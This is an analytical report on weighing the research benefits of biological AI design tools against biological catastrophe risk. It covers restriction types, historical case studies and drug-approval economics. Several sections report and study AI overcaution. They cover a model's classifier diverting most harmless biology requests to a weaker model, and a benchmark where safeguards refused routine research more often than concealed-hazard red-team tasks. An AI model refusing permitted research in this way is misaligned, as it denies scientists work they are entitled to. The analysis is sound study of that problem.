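# Weighing the research benefits of biological AI tools against the risk of a biological catastrophe

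## What is being weighed, and why the two sides are hard to compare

Biological design tools are AI models that predict or design biological molecules or whole genomes. Developers train them mainly on biological data, such as protein and gene sequences. Researchers use them to search for drugs, vaccines and new enzymes. Some of the same abilities could help a hostile person or a careless laboratory produce a pathogen that kills on a very large scale. Governments, research funders and developers therefore have to decide whether to restrict who can use the tools or what the tools can do, and how tightly.

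Restrictions on biological AI tools will delay some research and prevent some entirely. The good that research would have done is the forgone benefit. The other side of the comparison is a tail risk, meaning a small probability of a very large harm. In this case, the harm is a biological event, deliberate or accidental, that kills very many people.

### What the tools do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the shape from the chain. RFdiffusion instead starts with a researcher's requirement, such as binding to a particular spot on a toxin, and generates structures for new proteins that ought to meet it. The laboratory then makes a batch of candidates and tests which ones work. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) credits such tools with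 speeding up the design of antibodies and antivenoms.

Evo 2 does for genomes roughly what a language model does for text. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, and it can generate long new sequences. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes modelled on ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria. Laboratory tests of those designs produced 16 viable viruses, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The viruses are harmless to people. *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* (Pappas) reports that they are more than 90 percent similar to known viruses and infect only the bacterium *E. coli*. Later viruses of this kind might kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Nobody has published work that takes a new human pathogen all the way from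 AI design to laboratory validation.

General chatbots with biological skill differ from biological design tools. They learn from text of all sorts, answer in plain language, and can explain a protocol or suggest why an experiment failed. According to Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the difference that matters for risk is who gains. A chatbot mainly offers novices what experts already know, so more people might be able to attempt an attack. Novices can hardly use a design tool, but a skilled person with one might make something worse than any known pathogen. Either gain is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what was already available.

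A chatbot can refuse a request, but a protein or genome model can't, because it has no representation of what its user intends. Design tools are also cheap to train. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) put the cost of training one popular protein model at about $10,000, against a reported $63 million for the chatbot model GPT-4. Many small academic groups can therefore build design tools, and most give them away. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The analysts looked more closely at 57 leading tools, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The distinction between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear, since chatbots now operate design tools for users.

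### The main kinds of restriction

Restrictions can apply at any stage between the training data and the finished DNA.

- Developers can filter the training data, as Evo 2's did when they left out viruses known to infect humans.
- Holders of hazardous data can release them only to approved users.
- Developers can withhold a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, and let people use it only through an online interface that the developer can monitor and shut off.
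- Developers can vet users, checking who they are and where they work before opening the riskier functions.
- Software can block particular requests or outputs, at the cost of some false positives, which are harmless requests that it blocks by mistake.
- Regulators can set a threshold of computing power or capability above which a developer must report a model or submit it for review.
- Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their customers and the sequences they order, which limits what anyone can build from a tool's output.

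Several of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Users can then remove the safeguards on their own machines, and nobody can revoke their copies.

### Five differences between the losses

The research loss is spread thinly across many people, while the harm from a catastrophe is concentrated in one event. If an access rule took one week a year from each of 10,000 biologists, each loss would be small and few would complain, but together they would lose roughly 200 working years annually. *BioTIER* (Marshall et al., 2026), a test of which biological requests chatbots refuse, acknowledges that refusing harmless questions burdens legitimate scientists.

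The two sides also differ in timing. If a scientist cannot run a design today, a drug may reach patients in twelve years instead of eleven, whereas a pandemic pathogen does its damage within months of release. This affects the comparison because analysts usually give later benefits less weight than present ones, reducing them by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. But the release may be decades away, or may never happen.

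Any restriction strong enough to have an effect will almost certainly prevent some research, while a catastrophe is improbable in any given year. Evaluators can therefore at least try to observe the lost research, by surveying scientists or counting blocked requests, but they have almost no data on whether a restriction reduces the risk of catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the restriction prevented an attack or did nothing.

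Research delayed by a restriction can still be done later, because a later government can lift the restriction and scientists can resume the work. Nobody can recall a pathogen that is spreading, or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But delay can also do permanent harm, since patients may die before a delayed treatment arrives, and their deaths are as irreversible as those caused by an attack.

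People who die because a treatment came late are statistical victims. It may be possible to estimate how many there are, but no one can name them, and they never learn what they missed. The victims of a pandemic could be named, but only after it happened, and if a restriction prevents the pandemic, no one will ever know who they would have been. So those who want faster research and those who want restrictions can both fairly complain that the public does not see the people they are trying to protect.

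### The accounting rule

The standard way to put such unlike things on one scale is to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills ten million people means 10,000 expected deaths a year, although in a typical year no one dies from such an event.

Applied to this problem, expected value gives a simple rule. A restriction is worth having if

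*fall in the probability of catastrophe × harm > research slowed × value of that research*

Substitution shrinks both sides, since an attacker may turn to another tool and a researcher to another supplier or method.

Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose a year of restriction lowers the chance of the ten-million-death event from 0.10% to 0.09%. That averts 1,000 expected deaths, or 500 if attackers' substitutes cancel half the effect. Suppose the restriction also delays by one month research that will eventually save 20,000 lives a year. The delay leads to about 1,670 deaths, or about 330 if researchers can work around four-fifths of it. With both adjustments, the restriction averts more deaths than it causes, 500 to 330. But if the chance falls only to 0.095%, then after the same adjustments the restriction averts 250 deaths, fewer than the 330 it causes. A difference of 0.005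 percentage points, in a quantity that nobody has measured, reverses the result.

Counting deaths leaves out illness and gives a child's death the same weight as a ninety-year-old's. Health economists therefore often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is one year of life in full health, and a year in health that people rate half as good counts as 0.5. A drug that gives 1,000 patients three extra years each at a quality of 0.8 yields 2,400 QALYs.

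Governments use the value of a statistical life to compare health effects with money, such as research budgets or the running costs of a safeguard. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and is not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. The method suits road barriers and air filters. Applying it to an event that kills a large part of a country's population is an extrapolation, because people's spending on small personal risks doesn't measure what they would give to keep their society from collapsing.

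"Catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes, so the left side of the rule is a sum over many possible events. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates laboratory accidents, which are frequent and usually lower in consequence, from misuse, which is rarer and often more severe. The two sides of the rule also depend on each other. Design tools help to make vaccines and diagnostics, so a poorly designed restriction can increase the harm a pandemic would do. Chan and colleagues count this defensive value as a form of biosecurity in its own right. An analyst has to enter it on only one side of the rule.

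### Three positions

Those who stress catastrophe point out that nobody can undo a pandemic or an open release, and most of them ask for narrow limits. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should be wary of restricting biological data. They propose five tiers, in which the vast majority of data would stay unrestricted and the strictest controls would cover data on what makes viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 both did worse on virus tasks when their developers left viral data out of training, and Evo 2 improved when researchers trained it further on human-infecting viruses, which suggests that controlling the data could work. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the tiers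 would need revision if that approach generalises. They would also lift the limits on data about any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak.

Many developers of these tools stress openness. Moulange and colleagues favour a range of safeguards, but they too say that free access to code and data drives modern science, because it lets others check and extend results. Rivera reports that developers also argue that a design on a screen harms no one, since somebody must still make it and test many candidates to find one that works. They therefore think checks belong at the point where a design becomes physical DNA. Developers tend to regard strict controls as too prescriptive for risks they consider minimal and poorly defined. Rivera judges that most academic groups could not afford to run a controlled-access service, and concludes that controlled access is probably the wrong measure for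 current tools. He does not think the developers' argument will hold indefinitely, because better tools will need less testing.

A third group would rather speed up science and look for separate ways to cut the probability or harm of a catastrophe that slow almost no research. According to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports DNA screening but calls it one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Edward You, who worked on DNA screening guidance at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's use in biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes four of its seven chapters to detection, attribution, response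 and resilience. Some public money is going to this approach. The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with up to £300 million in state funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The weakness of this approach is that defences have to exist before the pathogen does, and Chan and colleagues describe public-health agencies as under-resourced and slow to validate new defensive technology.

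### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Binding rules apply mostly to DNA orders, pathogen research and general chatbots, and hardly at all to design tools. A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded laboratories. Pending bills in both chambers of Congress could extend screening to them. Many of the companies likely to be covered want such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, signed FAI's June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory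 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Chan and colleagues add that a US policy of July 2026 bars federal support for defined kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new traits.

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report biological models above a threshold of computing power, but the government has since rescinded it. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate biological risks, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains. Halstead, writing soon after the Act passed, read it as not covering specialised biological tools. The safeguards on the AI-designed bacterial viruses were largely voluntary. Allison Berke of RAND, a research organisation, told Pappas that American lawmakers seem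 to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act, and Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist, said that policymakers also worry about stopping useful research.

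## Measuring how much research a restriction slows or stops

Under the accounting rule, estimating the harm from a restriction starts with how much research it slows or stops. That amount is hard to observe because the research either never happened or has not happened yet.

### Four ways to lose research

Suppose a university group wants to design a protein that neutralises a snake toxin, but the best AI model for the job refuses anything to do with toxins. The refusal delays the work if the group waits for permission, or for a less strict version of the model, and gets the same result some months later. The group may instead abandon the project, or the research may move to a company or a foreign laboratory with better access. The group may also carry on with a worse method, such as an older model, and either spend more to get the result or get a poorer one.

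Research is lost for good only when a project is abandoned. If a project relocates, the world may lose nothing, though the group can lose a great deal. An analyst will overstate the damage by treating every affected project as lost, and understate it by counting only cancelled projects.

The four effects also show up in different evidence. Delay appears in dated records, for example as a longer time between a grant award and the first experiment. Abandonment is the hardest to see because scientists rarely publish accounts of what they didn't do, but withdrawn grant applications and scientists who stop publishing in a field give some evidence of it. Relocation appears in the addresses on papers. A worse method raises the cost of each result, or the number of candidate molecules a laboratory has to make and test before it finds one that works.

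These records are of little use without an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing the restricted field with a similar one that the restriction did not affect. They could make this comparison for two American policies from the early 2000s.

### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and white-supremacist ties, used a false letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law at the time stopped him from owning them. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces to this incident the American rules on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as severe threats. From 1997 laboratories had to register before they shipped or received one. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the USA PATRIOT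 Act barred several categories of people from possessing select agents, and a 2002 law on bioterrorism made laboratories register any they held and submit their staff for security checks.

M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for effects of the two laws on published research. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a control.

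The restricted fields were thriving by most ordinary signs, with more papers from more authors each year. Several predicted harms did not appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few gatekeeper institutions had taken over. However, individual authors entered and left the restricted fields faster than the control field. Joint work with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for the part of anthrax research that didn't use live, virulent bacteria.

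The large change was in cost. The first two columns below give Morse's figures for papers per million dollars of American research funding. The other two are calculated from those by division.

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

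Papers became more expensive even where the rules did not apply, so the last column is a fairer estimate than the one before it. As Morse cautions, it still does not isolate the effect of the rules. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research surged in the same years the rules were introduced, and a field whose budget suddenly grows is likely to spend a lot on buildings and new researchers before it publishes more papers. Counting papers also doesn't measure whether the later ones were better.

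Interviews give more direct evidence of delay. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reports that some scientists told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, said that clearance to enter a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample out of Germany. Army regulations went beyond the two federal laws, so the laws don't account for all of this delay. These are recollections from people with a grievance, and there is no control group, but the increase in clearance time would still be large even if it were somewhat exaggerated.

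Vetted access to an AI tool resembles the select-agent regime fairly closely, since both require scientists to prove who they are before starting work. The study suggests that such a regime can impose a real burden even while the easiest statistic, the number of papers, goes up. The size of that burden can't be applied to AI tools, because select-agent rules covered physical samples in a few hundred registered facilities that had to pay for guards and walls, whereas an online identity check is cheap. The government also greatly increased funding for anthrax research as it tightened the rules. A restriction on AI tools would not normally bring new funding, so the same burden might reduce the number of papers instead of raising the cost of each one.

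### Stem cells from 2001 to 2007

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on these cells to lines that already existed. Most of those lines were contaminated by mouse cells, which made them poorly suited to therapies. Researchers could still use private or state money to study newer lines.

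Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what followed. They counted the citations that 16 core stem-cell papers from before the policy received each year, assuming that scientists who build on a discovery cite it. Their control was 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was also an American breakthrough of 1998. Laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields. The researchers then separated American from foreign citing papers and measured how far American citations fell behind in stem cells, beyond any change in RNA interference. This difference-in-differences design removes trends common to both fields, such as the general spread of science to other countries.

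American follow-on work was 51% below the expected level in 2001, about 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a gap. The top 25 American universities lost about 33% on average over the period and had almost caught up after 2003, while other American institutions lost about 46% and recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell in 2001 but then held up. Harvard's privately funded stem-cell institute, which opened in 2004, had raised about $50 million by 2006, and its scientists kept the work physically separate from anything with federal support. Few institutions could do the same. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage, a prominent researcher at the Salk Institute, as saying "I'm limiting my effort in this field", because private fundraising and a second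 laboratory took resources from other work.

The policy can't have caused much of the fall in 2001, because it came in August and a paper takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem-cell grant proposals on hold. The expectation of a rule can evidently slow research before the rule exists, and a study that measures only from the date a restriction takes effect will miss this earlier slowdown.

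The percentages also compare countries, so they don't measure how much research the world lost. If American and foreign laboratories each had 100 projects and 20 of the American ones moved abroad, the count would be 80 against 120. American output would be a third below foreign output, although the world would have lost nothing. The citation data can't show how much of the real gap came from such moves. Citations also miss scientists who left for unrelated work.

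The recovery is encouraging for AI tools because it shows that determined scientists find ways around a restriction, at least where money can buy one. Unlike a second laboratory, a model that its developer won't release can't be bought, though some scientists will turn to open models. A researcher who waits six years for access will also have missed many generations of AI tools.

Choosing a control would also be harder. Furman and colleagues rejected research on adult and animal stem cells as their main control because scientists shut out of embryonic work could move into it and distort the comparison. When they tried it anyway, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. AI models now have uses in almost every branch of biology, so it is not obvious which branch could serve as the control, as RNA interference did in their study.

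### The Claude Fable 5 case

The most instructive recent restriction is on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model released in June 2026. It shares its weights with Mythos 5, which is less restricted. Models of this class can operate biological design tools, though they are not such tools themselves. In one study, Mythos 5 used protein-design software without human help and matched or beat skilled operators, and nine of the 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates.

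Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests in risky fields. When a classifier detected biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, almost every biology request triggered a fallback, including harmless ones.

Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. The company said it was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups and partly because its new models could do more real science. In one test, the new models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used to carry gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

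Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that useful and harmful requests often look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. The company also says that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. So the alternative to blocking biologists was, at least in part, to delay everyone else, and either choice meant forgoing some benefits.

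*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the filter and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules defining what the classifier should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

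Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly got through, as did more clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The trade publication R&D World likewise links the 85% to harmless, elementary biology and medicine.

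We can therefore learn very little about research from the 85% figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter had caught 1,000 requests a day, 900 from patients and students and 100 from working scientists. An 85% cut would leave 150 a day, which could include all 100 of the scientists' requests. The launch statement's other figure, that safeguards of every kind triggered in under 5% of sessions, has a similar weakness. If biologists account for one session in a hundred, the filter could trigger in all of their sessions and raise the overall rate by only one percentage point.

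Scientists gained access separately and slowly. Later in August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus-class models, but that an access programme the company was setting up with the US government had its first participants. In September the programme, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, was open by invitation to selected American organisations, according to R&D World. The page for a newer model, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, invites life scientists to apply, and those who pass get versions of the company's models with more permissive biology safeguards. Other developers have similar programmes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for vetted institutions, says that the standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

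All four effects could be present here. A scientist who gets an answer from Opus is using a worse method, one who waits for verification is delayed, and work may move to the organisations that got access first. Whether any work has been abandoned is unknown. Anthropic published how often its safeguards triggered and how much that rate fell, but it published no estimate of the research lost or the risk avoided.

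The number of blocked requests would not show how much research a restriction slows or stops, even if the company released all its counts. A frustrated scientist may send the same request ten times, which inflates the count. The count also drops when scientists learn that the model won't help and stop asking, even though the restriction still hinders their research as much as before.

Reports of what the unrestricted model can do also don't measure the loss directly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for the company's own protein experts. A blocked scientist loses only the difference between Mythos 5 and the next best model, which is smaller than the full speedup. The speedup also applies to only part of the work. If computer design takes ten weeks of a five-year project, doing it ten times faster saves nine weeks, or about 3.5% of the total.

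### What refusal benchmarks measure

Outside testers can at least find out which requests get blocked. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. One is to design small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom designer might. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional requests that look ordinary but conceal a hazard, such as an attached sequence file that encodes a toxin. The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that lets it work as an agent.

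Refusal rates across configurations ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused legitimate work more often than concealed threats. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the safeguards were reacting to the wording of a request rather than its biology. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, which run outside the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

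These results are relevant to Fable 5, although the test did not include it. Anthropic's Opus models, including Opus 4.8, were the strictest in both halves of the test. A biologist whose request fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might well have been refused again, so Anthropic's description of the fallback as "a far better experience than an outright refusal" probably wasn't true for everyone.

A refusal rate is still a long way from a quantity of research. Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks that sit close to the line, and they say that an ideal system need not accept all of them. A plant geneticist may never send anything similar. The test also stops at the refusal, whereas a real scientist would rephrase the request or try another model. To get from a refusal rate to a slowdown an analyst needs two more numbers:

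*slowdown = share of working time that depends on the tool × refusal rate × extra time that a refused task takes*

Suppose scientists would use the model for tasks that take up 5% of their working time, the model refuses 40% of those tasks, and each refused task takes 50% longer by other means. The slowdown is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1%. The 40% is close to a measured figure, but the other two numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured either. If scientists used the model for 20% of their work, the slowdown would be 4%.

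### Why a large loss can escape notice

A slowdown of 1% across 20,000 researchers comes to 200 researcher-years every year, as if a fair-sized institute had closed.

No single laboratory would notice the restriction's effect on its output. A group of ten people that publishes five papers a year would lose one paper every 20 years, while chance alone changes its output by about two papers from one year to the next. A failed freezer or a departing student would set the group back far more than the restriction would.

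Even with data pooled from all the laboratories, a 1% fall in output would take many years to detect. The 20,000 researchers, in 2,000 groups of this kind, would publish 10,000 papers a year. To distinguish a 1% fall from chance by two standard errors, the usual minimum, an analyst would need about 80,000 papers from before the restriction and 80,000 from after it. That is eight years of data on each side, with nothing else changing in the meantime. Neither the method used by Furman and colleagues nor the one used by Dias and colleagues would detect so small a change. Furman and colleagues could detect the stem-cell effect because it was around 50% and fell on one small field, and Dias and colleagues were measuring a several-fold change.

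A lack of visible damage is therefore poor evidence either that a restriction is harmless or that it causes a hidden loss, since both cases would look the same.

The loss may instead be concentrated in a few specialities. If 400 virologists and toxicologists lost half their working time and the other 19,600 researchers lost none, the average loss would still be 1%. A loss that concentrated is detectable, and it is perhaps the more likely pattern given what Fable 5 still blocked after August. Investigators would do better to start with the most exposed specialities than with biology as a whole.

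Developers could use verification programmes, which give qualified laboratories access to a restricted tool, to measure how much the restriction slows research. If more qualified laboratories apply than a developer can admit at once, it could draw lots for the order of entry and compare those admitted early with those still waiting. The comparison could use outcomes that change within months, such as the days from a design to its first test, the number of candidates made for each success, and the projects that each group starts or drops. Admission by invitation makes the comparison unreliable, because invited organisations probably differ from the rest in money and talent.

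## Valuing delayed medical progress in lives and money

A slowdown in research harms patients when treatments reach them late or never. An analyst who has estimated the slowdown can convert it into lost health by multiplying four quantities:

*health lost = yearly health gain of the innovation × length of the delay × probability that the innovation succeeds × share of the delay due to the restriction*

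Suppose a drug still in the laboratory would add 100,000 years of life for every year that doctors used it, and its arrival is delayed by half a year. More than 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, according to 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, so a 10% chance of success is generous for a drug that has not reached trials. If the restriction caused half of the delay, and funding gaps and failed experiments caused the rest, the expected loss from the restriction is 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2,500 life-years. Leaving out the chance of success and the restriction's share of the delay would give 50,000, which is 20 times as much.

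The figure of 100,000 is realistic for a major cancer drug. Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, examined 27 trials in which a treatment lengthened survival. For each trial, they multiplied the gain in median survival by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. Approving a treatment one year sooner would have added a median of 79,920 life-years worldwide. But they chose drugs that had already worked, and they assumed that every dying patient would receive the drug, including those whose health systems could not pay for it. A typical new drug would add far fewer life-years.

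### Why "only delayed" is a permanent loss for some

Even if a restriction only delays research, patients who need the resulting treatment during the delay permanently lose its benefit. *Unintended Regulatory Caused Early Death* gives a rough calculation for bevacizumab, a drug for bowel cancer. Doctors heard the results of the main trial in June 2003, and European regulators approved the drug about 20 months later, in January 2005. Some 25,800 Europeans a year might have qualified for it, so about 43,000 missed the chance to benefit during the delay. At four extra months of life each, they lost roughly 14,300 life-years in total.

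A delay can also do harm without killing anyone. If 200,000 people live with a painful condition, and a treatment would raise their quality of life from 0.7 to 0.8, a half-year delay would lose 10,000 QALYs, even if they all recover afterwards.

Each year of delay to a drug loses one year of its benefit, however many decades the drug then stays in use. But other discoveries that build on the drug may arrive late too, and the formula then has to count the loss from each of them.

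### Putting a price on the lost years

Life-years alone are enough to compare the health lost to a restriction with the deaths it might prevent, but comparing either with a budget requires a dollar value per life-year. The 2,500 life-years in the example are worth $250 million at $100,000 per life-year and $750 million at $300,000.

The best-known estimates of what medical progress is worth come from *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), by the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel. They used what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death to estimate the value of longer lives to the whole American population. By their estimates, gains in life expectancy after 1970 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, and a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion.

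Delaying that 1% fall by a year would lose only the first year of a benefit that continues indefinitely, or about $15 billion at a discount rate of 3%. Advocates of faster research sometimes quote the full value of such gains as though a delay would forfeit all of it. Still, $15 billion is a very large sum for one year, which is why economists take small changes in the speed of medical research seriously.

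In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the economist Matt Clancy uses a figure of $70 in social value for each dollar spent on science. Neil Beagrie and John Houghton estimated in 2016 that the open gene and protein databases of the European Bioinformatics Institute save their users work worth £1 billion to £5 billion a year. Neither figure gives the value of one tool, because both cover much broader activities, and the value of individual science projects varies enormously around the average.

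The monetary value assigned to a year of life also depends on income. People in rich countries can pay more to avoid a risk, so a method based on willingness to pay values a year of life in Boston more highly than one in Bihar. An analyst comparing the benefits of drugs for wealthy patients with the harm from a pandemic that would kill people everywhere should either use the same monetary value for everyone's life-years or leave them unconverted.

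### The debate over slow drug approval

Economists have argued about the cost of medical delay for more than 50 years, mostly over the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. In a 1973 evaluation of the law, the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic summary, reports that he also found no fall in the proportion of ineffective drugs. He put the law's net cost at $300–400 million a year, in the dollars of the time, from illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

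The drop was abrupt, which supports Peltzman's view that the law caused it. But the thalidomide scandal came at almost the same time and could have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. New combinations of existing drugs had also already been declining since the late 1950s. Later economists therefore used the British drug industry as a control. In 1974 William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which British patients got some medicines years before Americans did. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) relies on both Peltzman and Wardell to argue that slow ethics approvals kill people.

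Europe now lags behind the United States in approving cancer drugs. Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues (2020), in *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs*, found that Europe approved 12 of these drugs an average of 242 days later. Such a delay is easier to measure than the loss from a drug that nobody developed, but regulators can't be blamed for all of the lag, since companies choose where to apply first.

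The most careful attempt to measure the benefits and harms of faster drug review in the same units concerns the user-fee acts. Under these laws, the first of which dates from 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA and the agency commits to review deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of the faster reviews. They found that companies and patients together gained $14–31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also set an upper limit of about 56,000 life-years lost to unsafe drugs, by attributing to the acts all the harm from drugs approved under them and later withdrawn, and by assuming that those drugs had helped nobody. Even with these assumptions, the life-years gained were at least 2.5 times the life-years lost.

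The gain and the harm were estimated from different kinds of evidence, however. The gain is a sum of money divided by $100,000 per life-year, so at $300,000 it would shrink by two-thirds, and the low end of its range would fall below the upper limit on the harm. The harm was estimated from side effects that doctors, patients and companies chose to report to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported.

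The painkiller Vioxx shows how much this matters. Merck sold it from 1999 until 2004, then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The voluntary reports pointed to 1,349 deaths. In 2005, David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues used a large Californian health insurer's records to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these were fatal, as they thought, at least 38,700 people died. With Philipson and colleagues' estimate of about 16 years of life lost per death, the total is around 627,000 life-years, twice the highest estimate of the life-years gained from the acts.

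Vioxx was a single rare failure, but its harm was large enough to outweigh years of steady gains, and the first analysis missed this because it used a poor source for the rare harm. This doesn't prove that the acts did net harm, because a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. If the drug had reached the market a year later and sold for just as long, the acts would have changed when the deaths occurred but not how many there were. An analyst of biological AI tools could miss a rare harm in the same way, and would have no insurance records to correct the error.

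### How much caution suits which disease

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. The usual statistical standard limits the first error by giving a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what the limit would be if it depended on the harm each error does. They used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from the two errors, then looked for the trial design that minimised the expected harm to patients.

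For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, around ten times the standard limit, because patients who will soon die lose far more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the standard. On this analysis, whether the FDA is too conservative or too aggressive depends on the disease. An earlier version of the paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), also gave limits of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

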